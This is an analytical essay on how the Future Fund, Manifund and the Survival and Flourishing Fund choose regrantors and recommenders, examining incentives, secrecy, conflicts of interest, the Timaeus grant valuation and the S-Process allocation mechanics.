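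One use for a reserve was to top up active regrantors' budgets, which partly makes up for quick vetting. A funder who knows little about someone can start them on $100,000, look at their grants and then decide whether to give them another $500,000. But this only works with people who make grants, and by mid-June more than half of the regrantors had made none, so the fund had learned very little about whether it had chosen those people well.

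The fund also paid regrantors based on how many grants they made and how good it thought those grants were. Part of the pay depended on whether the fund later chose to support the same projects itself. The fund did not publish the rates.

This last part rewards a regrantor for finding a project before the staff would have considered it. It also rewards guessing what the staff will like, even though the scheme was meant to find projects the staff would miss. Paying for volume means that, when the budget is about to lapse, a regrantor earns more from a mediocre grant than from no grant. Austin Chen of Manifund suspected that the scheme had created bad incentives and looked bad, and Manifund's first regrantors were volunteers. Neither Chen nor the fund gave an example of a grant that the pay had distorted. With so many regrantors inactive in June, the more obvious problem at that stage was that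 the pay had not got them started.

### How much the regrantors gave away

The figures in the June review by Beckstead and colleagues can be used to compare the fund's three ways of making grants up to mid-June.

| Route | All grants | Grants for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168, about $31m | 60, about $11m |
| Open call | 69, about $27m | 15, about $5m |
| Staff | 25, about $73m | 1, about $5m |

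Regrantors made nearly four-fifths of the fund's AI grants and supplied about half of its AI money. The second figure is strongly affected by a $5m grant to Ought, which was building a research assistant on top of language models. If the fund counted that grant as AI, which seems likely, the other 59 AI grants averaged about $100,000.

The same pattern holds across the whole programme, where eleven regrants of $500,000 or more made up about $23m of the $31m. If each came from one person, at most eleven regrantors, about a tenth of the total, directed nearly three-quarters of the money. Choosing who got a large budget therefore seems to have mattered much more to the grants as a whole than choosing who got onto the list.

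The total the regrantors gave away is less clear. When Manifund launched its own programme in July 2023, it said the Future Fund had distributed about $100m over six months. This is probably too high. ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022), a news item based on the fund's figures, puts regrantors' commitments at just over $50m on 1 September, and the staff's at another $160m.

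Between mid-June and 1 September, regrantors committed a little under $2m a week. At that rate, their total would have reached roughly $57m when the trial finished at the end of September. To reach Manifund's figure of $100m, they would have had to commit almost as much in the last month as in all the months before it. They may have rushed to use expiring budgets, but there is no sign of a rush that large. It seems more likely that somebody confused the amount committed with the amount set aside, which was also $100m.

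After FTX collapsed in November, a commenter on *How can I access information about FTX Fund grants* (Smith, 2022) added up the fund's published grants and got $132.7m, but did not say whether this included regrants. If it did, regrants are very unlikely to have totalled $100m, because the staff and the open call had already accounted for about that much by June. All these figures are for grants that the fund had announced or promised, and some recipients may never have got the money because of the collapse.

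### What drawing lots could have shown

Chance partly decided who got a budget and who got only the shorter form. Beckstead and colleagues wanted to try several versions of the programme and hoped to avoid "interpersonal drama" over who was in and how much they had. Someone who missed out on a budget could put it down to luck. They reported less drama than they had expected. They did not publish how many places they filled by chance, or whether chance ever determined who got into the programme at all.

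Funders normally give budgets to the people they trust most. If those people make better grants than everyone else, it is hard to tell whether the budgets helped or the people were better to begin with. Drawing lots removes this problem because the two groups start out alike on average. Suppose the fund had 100 candidates it thought equally good, gave budgets to 50 chosen by lot, and gave the other 50 the form. If both groups had come up with equally good grants, budgets would have been unnecessary, and the fund could have invited many more people at less risk. If the budget holders had done better, that would suggest people search harder for grants when they are fairly sure the grants will be funded.

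Even a clean version of this trial would have been small. If 45% of the 50 budget holders made a grant, the share in the other group would have to be about 26% or lower for chance to be an unlikely explanation of the difference. Comparing the quality of the grants would have been harder still, because so much of the money went into a few large ones that the success or failure of a single $5m grant could have decided the result.

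Parker Whitfill, a commenter on the June review, wanted to use the randomness to find out which traits make someone a good grantmaker. Economists study judges in a similar way. When courts assign cases at random, strict and lenient judges see similar cases, so a difference in results probably comes from the judges. But regrantors found their own projects, so a bold regrantor and a cautious one would have been looking at different projects, and these traits weren't randomly assigned either. The fund could have learned whether a budget made more difference to bold people than to cautious ones, which is useful but doesn't quite answer Whitfill's question.

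Whitfill also proposed comparing projects that barely got funding with projects that barely missed it, and approving some grants at random. Any of these studies would have required someone to assess both the funded and the rejected projects a few years later.

Nobody seems to have done so. The June review has no separate figures for grants from recommenders, so even a rough comparison is impossible. The staff planned a more systematic review after the trial ended, and guessed that the programme should continue in some form. They had resigned by 11 November, and no result of the randomisation appears to have been published. When Young asked in November 2026 which grants from that period had done the most harm, there was no published evaluation to consult.

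### Whether to name the regrantors

Brian Tan asked in March 2022 whether the Future Fund would announce its regrantors. Aschenbrenner answered that the fund had no plans to publish the list for now. In July another reader, Quinn, asked for a list sorted by problem area, so that people with projects could email the right regrantors.

Other readers mostly defended the secrecy. Jeff Kaufman guessed that regrantors on a public list would get too many requests to handle. He also thought Quinn had misread the purpose of the programme, which was to use what people already knew about the projects around them rather than to add a hundred more funders taking applications.

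Ryan Carey worried that a public list of regrantors would be easy to game and would expose the fund to individual regrantors backing harmful projects. For illustration, suppose each regrantor has only a 2% chance of mistaking a particular harmful project for a good one. The chance that at least one says yes is about 10% if the founder can approach five regrantors, and about 87% if the founder can approach 100. A committee that averages its scores is much less vulnerable to this. The fund's screen would have caught some of these mistakes, and the staff reported that few of the proposed grants had looked harmful, but the regrantors' names were secret at the time.

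Secrecy probably protected regrantors from strangers more than from acquaintances. Someone in the same circles as several regrantors could hear about the programme from a friend and approach more than one of them, while an equally good researcher elsewhere had no one to write to. In October 2022 another reader, Carson Jones, asked whether people seeking money were supposed to look for regrantors, but got no answer. He suspected from the secrecy that they weren't.

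A commenter called Gavin said flattery had helped drive a former grantmaker he knew out of the work. He would probably have turned down a public role himself, because every new acquaintance might be after money. Linchuan Zhang, of the Long-Term Future Fund, shared the fear but wasn't sure the problem was worse than the way people already court those who can offer jobs or prestige. Gavin granted that secrecy risked nepotism, weak accountability and people putting too much effort into socialising in the San Francisco Bay Area, but he thought these were smaller problems. He added, though, that strangers had previously been able to apply through the open call, and the fund had no plans to run another one soon.

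The accountability problem is most serious where regrantors funded people they knew. The anonymous donor who had asked about applying warned that banning such grants would have blocked several of his most promising ones. He proposed labelling them clearly and staking the regrantor's reputation on them. Aschenbrenner confirmed that regrantors could fund acquaintances if they disclosed any conflict of interest to the fund, which might then refuse the grant. The fund published many of the grants but did not show who had chosen them. So only the fund could hold a regrantor to account for backing a friend, and an anonymous regrantor had no public reputation at stake.

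These conflicts are hard to eliminate. Zhang, writing as Linch (2022) in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*, observes that people with a conflict of interest often also know enough to judge the project well. Zhang at first stepped aside even for small conflicts but later did so mainly for close ties, much like the approach in the EA Funds policy. When a manager on a committee steps aside, a colleague can take over, but a regrantor who steps aside either doesn't make the grant or refers it to the fund's staff, who chose regrantors for knowledge the staff lacked.

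Few regrantors seem to have described publicly how the fund approached them. In June, Beckstead and colleagues quoted anonymous regrantors on what the role had done for them, not how they got it. One said they had become "much less complacent" about good projects that nobody was doing. The fund selected these remarks from people it was paying, so they are weak evidence that it chose regrantors well, but they suggest that some regrantors learned from the role.

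The fund could have partly lifted the secrecy. Gavin liked the idea of a regrantor posting anonymously about the kinds of projects they wanted, with a form attached, so that strangers could apply without learning who the regrantor was. That would have helped applicants but not people who wanted to check for conflicts of interest. For them, the fund could have released the names after the budgets expired, when there was little point in lobbying regrantors. The fund collapsed about six weeks after the trial ended, and there is no sign that it planned to release the names.

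## How Manifund and its donors choose regrantors

Manifund adopted the Future Fund's model in the summer of 2023 but dropped the secrecy. Its website lists every regrantor, along with the recipient and size of each grant and the regrantor's reasons for making it. Outsiders can therefore check much of whom Manifund chose and how they used the money.

### Who picked the first 14

An anonymous donor supplied $1.5m for the first 14 regrantors, and smaller grants from EA funders brought the total to about $2m. Manifund wrote that it had chosen people who shared its values and gave priority to preventing global catastrophes. It later told a reader on the forum LessWrong that the donor had chosen the regrantors with $400,000 budgets and its own team had chosen those with $50,000.

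So the few regrantors the donor chose controlled most of the money. Four budgets of $400,000 and ten of $50,000 would total $2.1m, slightly more than Manifund had, which means there were probably no more than three or four large budgets. If there were three, and all the others were $50,000, the donor's picks had $1.2m in total and the other 11 people had $550,000. Chen guessed that this donor had neither the time nor the interest to talk with regrantors as they went along. Choosing those three or four people may have been almost the only decision the donor made after giving the money.

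Manifund offered a budget to some of the people who answered its open call and offered others only a listing on its site, where visitors could give them money to pass on. Manifund's *What we're funding (week 1)* reports that 15 people applied in the first week, and that Manifund took on two of them and shortlisted four.

One of the two was Renan Araujo, who helped start longtermist projects at the research group Rethink Priorities. He had contacts in Southeast Asia, India and South America who might tell him about grants that other funders would miss. The other was Joel Becker, who had run projects such as EA Bahamas, knew a great many people in EA, and had made more profit than anyone else on Manifold, the prediction market Chen co-founded. Another regrantor thought he had been picked because of his own forecasting on Manifold. Unlike most qualifications in this field, a forecasting record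 can be built without knowing anybody. It is a test of judgement, but it is little evidence of whether promising researchers will tell you what they are working on.

Manifund had more candidates than it had money for, so even applicants who impressed the staff had to wait for a donor. After the first week, its waiting list included experts in catastrophe preparedness, European AI policy and campaigning for a moratorium on AI. Later in 2023, about one strong new candidate was applying each week, according to Manifund's *OpenPhil Grant Application*.

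Manifund's existing funding also seems to have limited whom it could choose. The first $2m was for longtermist regrantors, so within twelve hours of the launch Chen asked Lightspeed Grants for another $500,000 to back 5 to 20 "offbeat" people. He wanted to be free to bet on people who were less established or had nothing to do with EA. About $300,000 would go to the newcomers, at $15,000 to $60,000 each, and another $150,000 to regrantors who had done well. Chen hoped that three or four of the regrantors would become full-time grantmakers at established organisations, and thought this alone might justify the programme.

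A few regrantors have since taken on more grantmaking, mostly within Manifund. Marcus Abramovitch leads the Falcon Fund, a $500,000 scheme on Manifund's site. Grantmaking.ai, a new funding site within Manifund, also recruited him and two other Manifund regrantors, Ryan Kidd and Gavin Leech, as its first reviewers, according to *Find funding fast*.

### Whether the first cohort knew enough different people

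A commenter called Gideon argued that regranting is supposed to be good at exploring, but explores much less if the regrantors all know the same people. He saw no regrantors from Africa or Latin America and few from Asia, and he wanted more women and more people from the humanities. He also suggested appointing one regrantor sceptical of longtermism. The regrantor with the forecasting record replied that he lived in Latin America, and that this had basically no effect on what he funded. He thought Manifund should look for people who know about different opportunities, wherever they live.

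Manifund largely accepted Gideon's criticism. Chen called the cohort extremely centred on the United States and the San Francisco Bay Area, and said he especially wanted people elsewhere to apply. His colleague Rachel Weinberg was disappointed that it included so few people even from Britain, and attributed this to Manifund's contacts in San Francisco.

Another commenter thought that people starting something have to recruit mainly from those they know, unless they hide applicants' names in the application process, as EA Funds had done when it graded work tests.

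Applicants also have an interest in who gets a budget. One LessWrong reader asked Manifund to add a regrantor from the part of the field that studies cooperation between AI systems. The reader admitted to a conflict of interest, since such a regrantor would be easier to persuade to fund a particular project. Chen invited the reader to suggest names. A public roster makes this kind of lobbying easy and visible to others.

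### Two budgets for Manifund's own staff

Chen and Weinberg, who was building the Manifund site, each held one of the $50,000 budgets. An anonymous commenter on the launch post objected that Weinberg was the founder's girlfriend, was young and had no record as a grantmaker. The commenter also asked whether Chen was just choosing people he knew and liked.

Chen answered that the two of them had in fact married the month before. He had first hired Weinberg on a six-week contract, after consulting the advisory board of the charity behind Manifund and the blogger Scott Alexander, whose small-grants round needed a website. The budgets were mainly for testing their own product, because he thought they had to make grants themselves to build a good site for regrantors. He invited readers to judge Weinberg's code and the two grants she had made so far.

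One commenter took this to mean that the board had approved the arrangement. Chen had said only that he consulted the board about hiring her, and did not say whether it had considered the budget. He also said he had told the main donor in advance, which is a better safeguard. A commenter called Elizabeth wasn't fully satisfied with his answer, and thought the donor was the person entitled to object. But Manifund's team chose the $50,000 regrantors, and later that year the team was two people. If the same two people made up the team at the launch, the couple had appointed themselves and had no colleague who could refuse.

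Weinberg agreed that it looked bad. She wrote that nobody elsewhere would have hired her as a grantmaker, and that she initially told Chen she didn't want the role. She changed her mind because making grants had shown her what to fix, including the questions regrantors answer in their write-ups and how the site displays projects that need more money. She also pointed out that her $50,000 would otherwise have sat in a bank account.

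A commenter suggested that a $10,000 budget would test the site about as well as $50,000, with each grant a fifth as large, and liked the idea of small budgets as a trial for would-be grantmakers in general. Chen replied that $10,000 pays somebody's salary for a month or two, so it amounts to a single grant. But his own later grants suggest that it can fund several. Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, a public list of the programme's grants, has 30 from Chen between April 2025 and June 2026. None was larger than $10,000, and they averaged about $3,000. Many were small contributions to projects that other regrantors also backed, but they would have tested the site just as well. Although testing was a good reason to give the two some money to grant, it was a weak reason to give them $50,000 each.

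### The criteria of 2025

By 2025 the programme was specifically for AI safety. Manifund had raised $2.25m for it when it announced the first ten regrantors, each of whom would get at least $100,000. It also published its criteria for deciding whom to invite. The table gives the ten regrantors, their work at the time, and the approximate total of the grants Manifund lists for each up to June 2026.

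| Regrantor | Work when appointed | Grants by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | $450,000 |
| Joel Becker | METR, which measures what AI systems can do | $350,000 |
| Gavin Leech | Arb, a research consultancy | $170,000 |
| Richard Ngo | Independent researcher | $120,000 |
| Lauren Mangla | Constellation, an AI safety research centre | $100,000 |
| Thomas Larsen | AI Futures Project, a forecasting group | $100,000 |
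| Marius Hobbhahn | Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming | $80,000 |
| Lisa Thiergart | SL5 Task Force, on security for AI developers | None listed |
| Aidan O'Gara | Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | None listed |
| Tamay Besiroglu | Mechanize, an AI start-up | None listed |

Manifund wanted regrantors with good taste in projects and people. It compared the job to angel investing, where good investors have a record of being early and right, and to hiring, where you have to recognise talent. Some of the evidence of taste came from Manifund's own grants. Besiroglu, Thiergart and Hobbhahn had all been involved in projects that earlier regrantors funded, and Nanda had helped fund a review of AI safety research that Leech co-wrote. But a grant to Hobbhahn shows that someone recognised his talent, which doesn't mean he will recognise other people's. Manifund partly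 avoided this problem by describing budgets as something like a reward for past good work, since a reward can go to the best researcher even if that person isn't the best judge of others.

Manifund also wanted people with time, ideally at least five hours a month to talk to grantees and write up grants. A manager might be better than a researcher, because a manager's ordinary work brings in more leads. The time criterion probably comes partly from 2023, when grants came in more slowly than Manifund had hoped and it suspected that regrantors were just busy. The results in 2025 were better but uneven. Three of the ten regrantors have no grants on the list, and Manifund has not said whether they turned down their budgets, gave them back or never used them. People with good taste and a suitable network are likely to have demanding jobs, so a funder can't easily find ones who also have time.

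The coverage criterion applies to the group as a whole. Manifund considered places (the Bay Area, Washington, London and China), subjects such as evaluations, interpretability and policy, different kinds of organisation, and having people at rival AI companies. The ten covered the subjects fairly well, apart from policy. Nanda was the only one of them at a leading AI company, although Ethan Perez of Anthropic was also making grants by early 2026. None of the ten worked for a Chinese organisation.

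Their grants overlapped more than one would expect if each regrantor had been finding projects the others couldn't see. More than half of the roughly $2m went to projects that at least two regrantors supported, and five of them backed one research group, Forethought. Some of this overlap arose because regrantors can read each other's published reasons and join in. Hobbhahn, whom Manifund had picked as a specialist, apparently had money left after funding work in his specialty. In December 2025 he gave $25,000, about half of his remaining budget, to the organisation that runs LessWrong, and noted that he had meant to use the money for individuals working on scheming.

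Finally, Manifund preferred people without easy access to other money, for much the same reason as the Future Fund, so it mostly did not invite professional grantmakers. It said O'Gara, who already made grants at Longview, was an exception. Longview rarely considered grants below $200,000, so he could use a Manifund budget for small grants, and for ones that Longview might not want to endorse publicly. Manifund added that grantmaking may improve with practice. These are good reasons, but they apply to nearly every programme officer at a large foundation. They also remain untested, because the list includes no grants from O'Gara.

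### What donors could decide

In 2025, donors could give to the programme as a whole and let Manifund divide the money, add to the budget of a regrantor they trusted, or nominate a new regrantor. According to a copy of the rules from March 2025, Manifund offered help with nominations to people giving about $50,000 or more. It also asked large donors for another 5% to cover its costs. Manifund kept a veto over grants but does not seem to have published any criteria that a donor's nominee must meet.

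Well-known regrantors can attract donations because of their reputations. Guillem Lajara, who was planning how to divide a set of charitable funds, told Nanda that his group already intended to contribute to Nanda's budget. A donor who does this relies on the regrantor's reputation, and Nanda's is mainly for research.

The final amounts were much less equal than the starting ones. Nanda and Becker made about 40% of the grants by value, and Nanda gave away more than four times the minimum budget. Manifund does not say how much of the difference came from donors and how much from its own top-ups. Kidd, Perez, Alexandra Bates, Abramovitch and Chen, who were not among the first ten regrantors, gave away about $600,000 in total. Manifund had said it was still looking for regrantors, but did not explain how it chose these five.

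Many of these people run or advise organisations that also need funding. An earlier version of the rules let regrantors give to their own projects under closer scrutiny. By March 2025 they could do so only in certain circumstances, and generally could not fund their own salaries.

### The wish list of 2026

In 2026 Manifund published the names of people it wanted before most readers could know whether they had agreed. Many had said yes, according to Manifund, but it did not yet know whether others were interested. The list has 34 names in eight groups:

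- previous Manifund regrantors;
- other people with good records, such as Linchuan Zhang;
- employees of AI companies;
- investors;
- founders and successful grantees;
- people in policy and advocacy;
- people with unusual networks;
- "take-havers", who have good and distinctive opinions about AI.

Manifund now asked for at least one of taste, dealflow and hustle, and preferably more than one. Strength in one could make up for weakness in the others, which suits a large group better than a small one. Manifund still considered five hours a month ideal, but thought even quite busy people could do well if their jobs brought them good opportunities.

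The rule about professional grantmakers changed most. Manifund said it was excited to invite people from Coefficient Giving, Longview and the Swiss grantmaker Macroscopic, because their employers turn down some good grants as too small, too strange or off topic. This extends the argument for O'Gara to professional grantmakers in general. Manifund still leaned towards people with fewer other ways to give, and noted that its list had little overlap with the evaluators at Lightcone Commons.

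At least 15 of the 34 had been Manifund regrantors before. Manifund said it was happy with all its past regrantors, "possibly excepting Qualy the Lightbulb", but only five of the first ten from 2025 appear on the new list. Manifund didn't explain why Hobbhahn and Mangla, who had made grants, are missing. The only member of the group with unusual networks is a college student on leave to work at Constellation, and Manifund admitted it needed more people like that. The list also includes Leopold Aschenbrenner and Avital Balwit, who were on the old Future Fund team.

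Weinberg, by then a programme manager at Constellation, is too. Manifund listed her among the previous regrantors whose grants had looked good, and stated in brackets that she was married to Chen. The case for choosing her no longer depends on testing the website, and donors who object to the marriage can at least see that it was disclosed.

In its appeal to donors, Manifund said that $2m would pay for 10 to 15 regrantors with $100,000 each, plus top-ups. With $5m, it could give $200,000 each to 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each to 20 others. The later wish list proposes $50,000 for everyone on it if Manifund raised $2m, for a total of $1.7m. By then, Manifund seems to have preferred many small budgets even with the smaller sum.

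Manifund thinks that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000, because everyone knows of a few good opportunities and then runs out. But it also wants people who have made good grants to get more money for the next ones. The 2025 budgets followed the second idea, at least for Nanda and Becker. If regrantors do run out of good opportunities, the grants they make from large top-ups would be the ones to get worse.

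Manifund does not appear to have announced a final 2026 cohort or how much it raised for one. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) says that about $7.05m had passed through the site in 2026 by 1 November, but that total covers everything on Manifund. About $2.8m of it came from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a separate fund that makes some of its payments through the site.

### Regrantors who bring their own money

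Manifund considered employees of AI companies among its best regrantors. Some of them had become rich, so in 2026 it asked these employees to pay for part of their own regranting budgets. Leo Gao had already tried this by funding his own small grants and using Manifund for the logistics.

Anyone else with at least $50,000 to donate that year could ask to join as a self-funded regrantor. Manifund wanted to know roughly how much they would give and to what, and was most interested in people whose networks other funders did not reach. It would handle contracts and payments, let them fund individuals and companies, and introduce them to other regrantors.

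Manifund has little reason to assess the judgement of self-funded regrantors, since a bad choice wastes their own money. It needs only to check that each grant is legal and charitable. But self-funded regrantors appear alongside those Manifund picked for their judgement, and other funders pay attention to what regrantors support. A donor who followed a self-funded regrantor's lead would need to know that Manifund had not picked that regrantor for their judgement.

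### How much the Timaeus grant proves

Manifund's main evidence that it picks good regrantors is an early grant to Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure forms inside AI models during training. Four regrantors (Evan Hubinger, Weinberg, Abramovitch and Kidd) gave Timaeus about $143,000 in 2023. In 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into a new organisation, Resolution, which received $160m from Coefficient Giving.

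Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) calculates what that early money would be worth if Timaeus had been a start-up. The comparison fits Manifund's original aim, which was to create markets where donors could hold something like shares in charitable projects, according to *What happened to impact markets*.

1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023 from all sources.
2. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32m.
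3. $32m is about 53 times $599,700.
4. The regrantors' $143,000, multiplied by 53, comes to $7.6m.

That is more than the $5.2m Manifund's regrantors had given away in total, so Manifund concludes that this one grant more than paid for the programme.

The 20% is a guess, though arguably a cautious one, since Manifund thinks about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. The result falls below $5.2m if the right share is less than about 14%. Manifund also treats each year's donations as a single funding round and assumes donors would have received the same fraction of Timaeus every year.

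Those assumptions leave out dilution, which reduces earlier investors' share of a start-up when it issues new shares. Timaeus raised money again in 2024 and 2025, then received the large grant in 2026. If donors had received 20% of the organisation in each of those three years, the original stake would have shrunk to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of its original size, and would be worth about $3.9m. It would stay above $5.2m only if donors received less than about 12% in each round.

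Even a better formula would measure the wrong thing, because the $7.6m reflects how much money Timaeus and its partners later attracted, mostly from one funder, rather than how much they reduced the risks of AI. Coefficient Giving may well be right about Resolution, but even then the calculation shows only that Manifund's regrantors agreed with Coefficient Giving early.

It is also unclear how much the early grant changed. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Jesse Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have got its other funding anyway. Jesse Hoogland, who led the group, said the money let them start months earlier and that the regrantors' public backing helped them win later grants. Richardson works for Manifund and called his review low-confidence, but he wrote it in 2025, before the $160m, so Manifund was already praising this grant when nobody knew how large Resolution's would be.

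There is more reason to doubt that the other successes are representative. Manifund asked Anthropic's model Claude to rank its regrants in hindsight, then presented the first five and the eighth as its top hits. These six cost about $740,000, roughly a seventh of the money. Even ordinary regrantors would probably have some impressive results among 331 grants. A fairer test would follow every grant from one year, including those that achieved nothing.

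Even so, the details support part of Manifund's theory about whom to choose. Hubinger had mentored Hoogland, so he knew things about Hoogland's work that a donor could not have read anywhere. Weinberg and Kidd added money partly because Hubinger had endorsed the project. On this account, the valuable decision was to give Hubinger a budget. The project's success is weaker evidence that Weinberg was a good choice, even though she also funded it.

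Becker is the strongest example in favor of open applications. Manifund chose him and one other person from the first 15 applicants, and he made grants to two of the six top hits, including $7,200 to Rob Long, who later founded a group that studies whether AI systems could be conscious. Becker was already known through his many contacts in EA and his place at the top of Manifold's rankings, but he didn't need a nomination to apply.

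None of this compares the people Manifund chose with the people it passed over. The 2023 waiting list would have allowed a rough comparison, since a shortage of money had kept some good candidates out. Manifund could have asked those candidates which grants they would make with $50,000, then looked at those projects a few years later. It could still compare the regrantors the donor chose in 2023 with the ones it chose itself. The grants are all public, and only a list of the donor's choices is missing.

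## How the Survival and Flourishing Fund invites recommenders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders have steered far more money than Manifund's regrantors. The rounds from 2019 to 2025 listed in the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* total about $136m, excluding a Lightspeed Grants round that the fund reported alongside its own.

Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, writes that Jaan Tallinn created the fund largely so that other people would make his donation decisions. Tallinn could then truthfully tell people that the decisions weren't his, and worry less that they were talking to him to raise money. But he still has a large say in who makes the decisions and how much money each person directs.

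### Tallinn's list and the draw

The fullest account of how Tallinn chooses recommenders comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and was one of six recommenders in the second half of 2021. Tallinn first listed people he thought would do well, with some input from the other funders, and asked whether they would like to take part. He then selected the final group using some randomness and several rules of thumb, such as including a variety of perspectives and mixing new and returning recommenders.

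Mowshowitz did not explain why the selection was random. Randomness may have made it harder for applicants to guess whom to befriend before a round, and anyone left out would have had no reason to take it personally. But the draw included only people on Tallinn's list, so it could not select anyone he and the other funders had not thought of.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's answers to recommenders' questions for 2026 mention a list made with its funders, but no rules of thumb and no draw. The fund may have dropped these steps or left them out of the answers. Tallinn has been the only funder of the main rounds since 2024, so in practice "funders" now means him. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, also contributed money in the second half of 2023.

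Tallinn's fund seems willing to invite its critics. Mowshowitz's long account of 2021 was often scathing about EA and made clear that he was not an effective altruist. The fund had him back in 2024 and 2025.

### How much an invitation is worth

In 2021, recommenders gave the S-Process three settings for each project: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve in between. They also drew a curve for "hold", an imaginary organisation that represented keeping the money for future rounds.

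Each recommender's turn in the simulation was worth $1,000, and the funders decided how much each person could give in total.

Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, can each distribute $50,000 among three projects: a forecasting group, a research lab and a newsletter. Both value the first dollar to the forecasting group at 10. Ana values the first dollar to the lab at 5 and the first dollar to the newsletter at 0, and Ben's values for those two are reversed. For the projects they value, both think the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $100,000.

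Ana and Ben both start by funding the forecasting group. After 25 turns each, it has $50,000, and both value its next dollar at 5, the same value Ana puts on the first dollar to the lab and Ben puts on the first dollar to the newsletter. From then on, Ana gives mostly to the lab and Ben mostly to the newsletter, though both also give a little more to the forecasting group. When the money runs out, the forecasting group has $60,000 and the other two have $20,000 each. The newsletter therefore gets a grant even though half the panel thinks it is worthless.

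The table shows this result and what would happen in three other cases.

| Who directs the $100,000 | Forecasting group | Lab | Newsletter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | $60,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Ana and someone who agrees with her | $67,000 | $33,000 | $0 |
| Ana and Ben, but Ben pretends the forecasting group is worthless | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| One person whose values are the average of Ana's and Ben's | $78,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |

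If Tallinn had invited someone instead of Ben who agreed with Ana, the newsletter would have received nothing. Choosing the panel can therefore decide a project's outcome before anyone reads its application, especially if the project has only one likely supporter.

Ben also has a reason to be dishonest. If he hides his opinion of the forecasting group, Ana pays for all of it and he can give his whole $50,000 to the newsletter. Mowshowitz noticed the same temptation in 2021. When several recommenders liked the same organisation, whoever paid for it had less left for their other favourites. He believed everyone had resisted it, and noted that a recommender who went too far could lose much of their allocation and not be invited back. The fund therefore needs people who will report their opinions honestly even when this costs their favourite projects money. Such honesty is hard to test in advance,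 which may be one reason to include people who have served before.

Since 2024 the S-Process has also included the Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated participant that gives every recommender's estimates equal weight. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, it directed $1.69m of the $19.01m recommended in 2024. It helps projects that several recommenders like but none ranks first. The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, got $97,000 that year, all of it from the Synthetic Mean.

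The S-Process has no equivalent protection against projects that most recommenders dislike. In 2024 the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own rules, got $119,000 from a group of three recommenders and nothing from the others or from the Synthetic Mean. The grant went ahead even though two recommenders publicly disendorsed it.

In 2021, any recommender could at first keep a grant they opposed off the public list, though the grant would still go ahead. The recommenders unanimously agreed to give up this right because not using it would have looked like approval. Mowshowitz suggested letting people enter negative values for projects they considered harmful, with the numbers clearly visible to everyone else. The fund does not appear to have adopted this.

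An invited recommender now directs more money than in 2021, when six people directed $9.6m, an average of $1.6m each. In 2025 twelve people directed nearly $31m, an average of about $2.6m each. Projects could also get money more easily in 2021, because any one recommender would have handed back a substantial part of the total if they had controlled all of it. A project therefore mostly had to persuade one recommender that funding it was better than not spending the money.

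Mowshowitz (2024) reports in *The Big Nonprofits Post* that applications had more than doubled since 2021 and were consistently better. By 2025, according to Mowshowitz, many good applicants were outgrowing what the recommenders could support. So a project now has to rank high on the list of a recommender who has enough money to fund that far down.

### Hours, conflicts and anonymity

The Survival and Flourishing Fund requires recommenders to at least skim every application that has received an early grant from a Speculator. Recommenders may also ask organisations to apply. In 2021 they also had four meetings, one optional, each lasting hours.

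The fund sets a minimum number of hours for recommenders. Mowshowitz worked well beyond it in both 2024 and 2025, but still couldn't seriously investigate all the applications that might have excited him. Neither he nor the fund gives the number of hours, and the fund doesn't seem to publish whether or how much it pays recommenders.

Because recommenders have little time, the choice of whom to invite matters more. In 2021 some applicants got six- or seven-figure grants after very little research. Usually one recommender spent a few hours on each investigation, and many applications got no investigation, so recommenders relied on impressions they already had of an organisation or its staff. When Tallinn invites someone, he therefore largely gets the opinions that they and people they trust already hold.

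Mowshowitz wanted assistants to research every applicant before the recommenders started, which would make the recommenders' existing contacts less important. His main worry was that this might favour applicants whose work an assistant could easily assess.

Before the first meeting in 2021, the recommenders looked through the applications and declared any conflicts of interest, and the group then voted on them. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the organisation but could not fund it or otherwise join the discussion. Mowshowitz had to recuse himself from Lightcone Infrastructure, Habryka's organisation, and believed his recusal had cost it a fair amount of money.

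A recommender who stands aside hurts an applicant less here than on most committees, because another enthusiastic recommender can make up the difference. In 2025 Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, the chief executive and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were two of the six recommenders on the main panel. That panel recommended $46,000 for the institute, while another panel, of three people, recommended $1.56m. These amounts are consistent with Bourgon and Soares having stood aside, though the fund's results do not show who did.

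Mowshowitz, Habryka and Beth Barnes were three of the six recommenders in 2021. The other three chose to remain anonymous, which Mowshowitz regretted. Recommenders can publish their own estimates if they protect anonymous colleagues and respect applicants' privacy.

Anonymity probably spares recommenders some of the attention from fundraisers that Tallinn wanted to escape. It also prevents outsiders from checking recommenders' ties to the organisations they fund. One of the three people who directed almost $14m in 2025 is anonymous.

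### Mowshowitz's criticism of the 2021 panel

Mowshowitz thought Tallinn had chosen a very strong group of recommenders, who took the job seriously, cooperated and helped one another think. His criticism was that the other recommenders largely thought in EA terms, whether or not they would have called themselves effective altruists, even though the fund has no formal connection to EA. Only one of them shared many of his concerns.

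He described the round as "largely captured by the EA ecosystem". Most of the money went to organisations whose application titles had explicit EA branding, and he counted Lightcone among them.

He did not accuse anyone of deliberate favouritism. Groups close to EA were more likely to know about the fund and how to apply. Recommenders often knew these groups, or knew somebody who did, and had little time to get to know strangers. A credible EA label also made people assume that a group would behave responsibly.

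Mowshowitz had trouble getting his objections across, and speaking up could backfire. When he asked a question about the EA Infrastructure Fund at one meeting, the answer persuaded a colleague to give the fund far more than Mowshowitz thought sensible.

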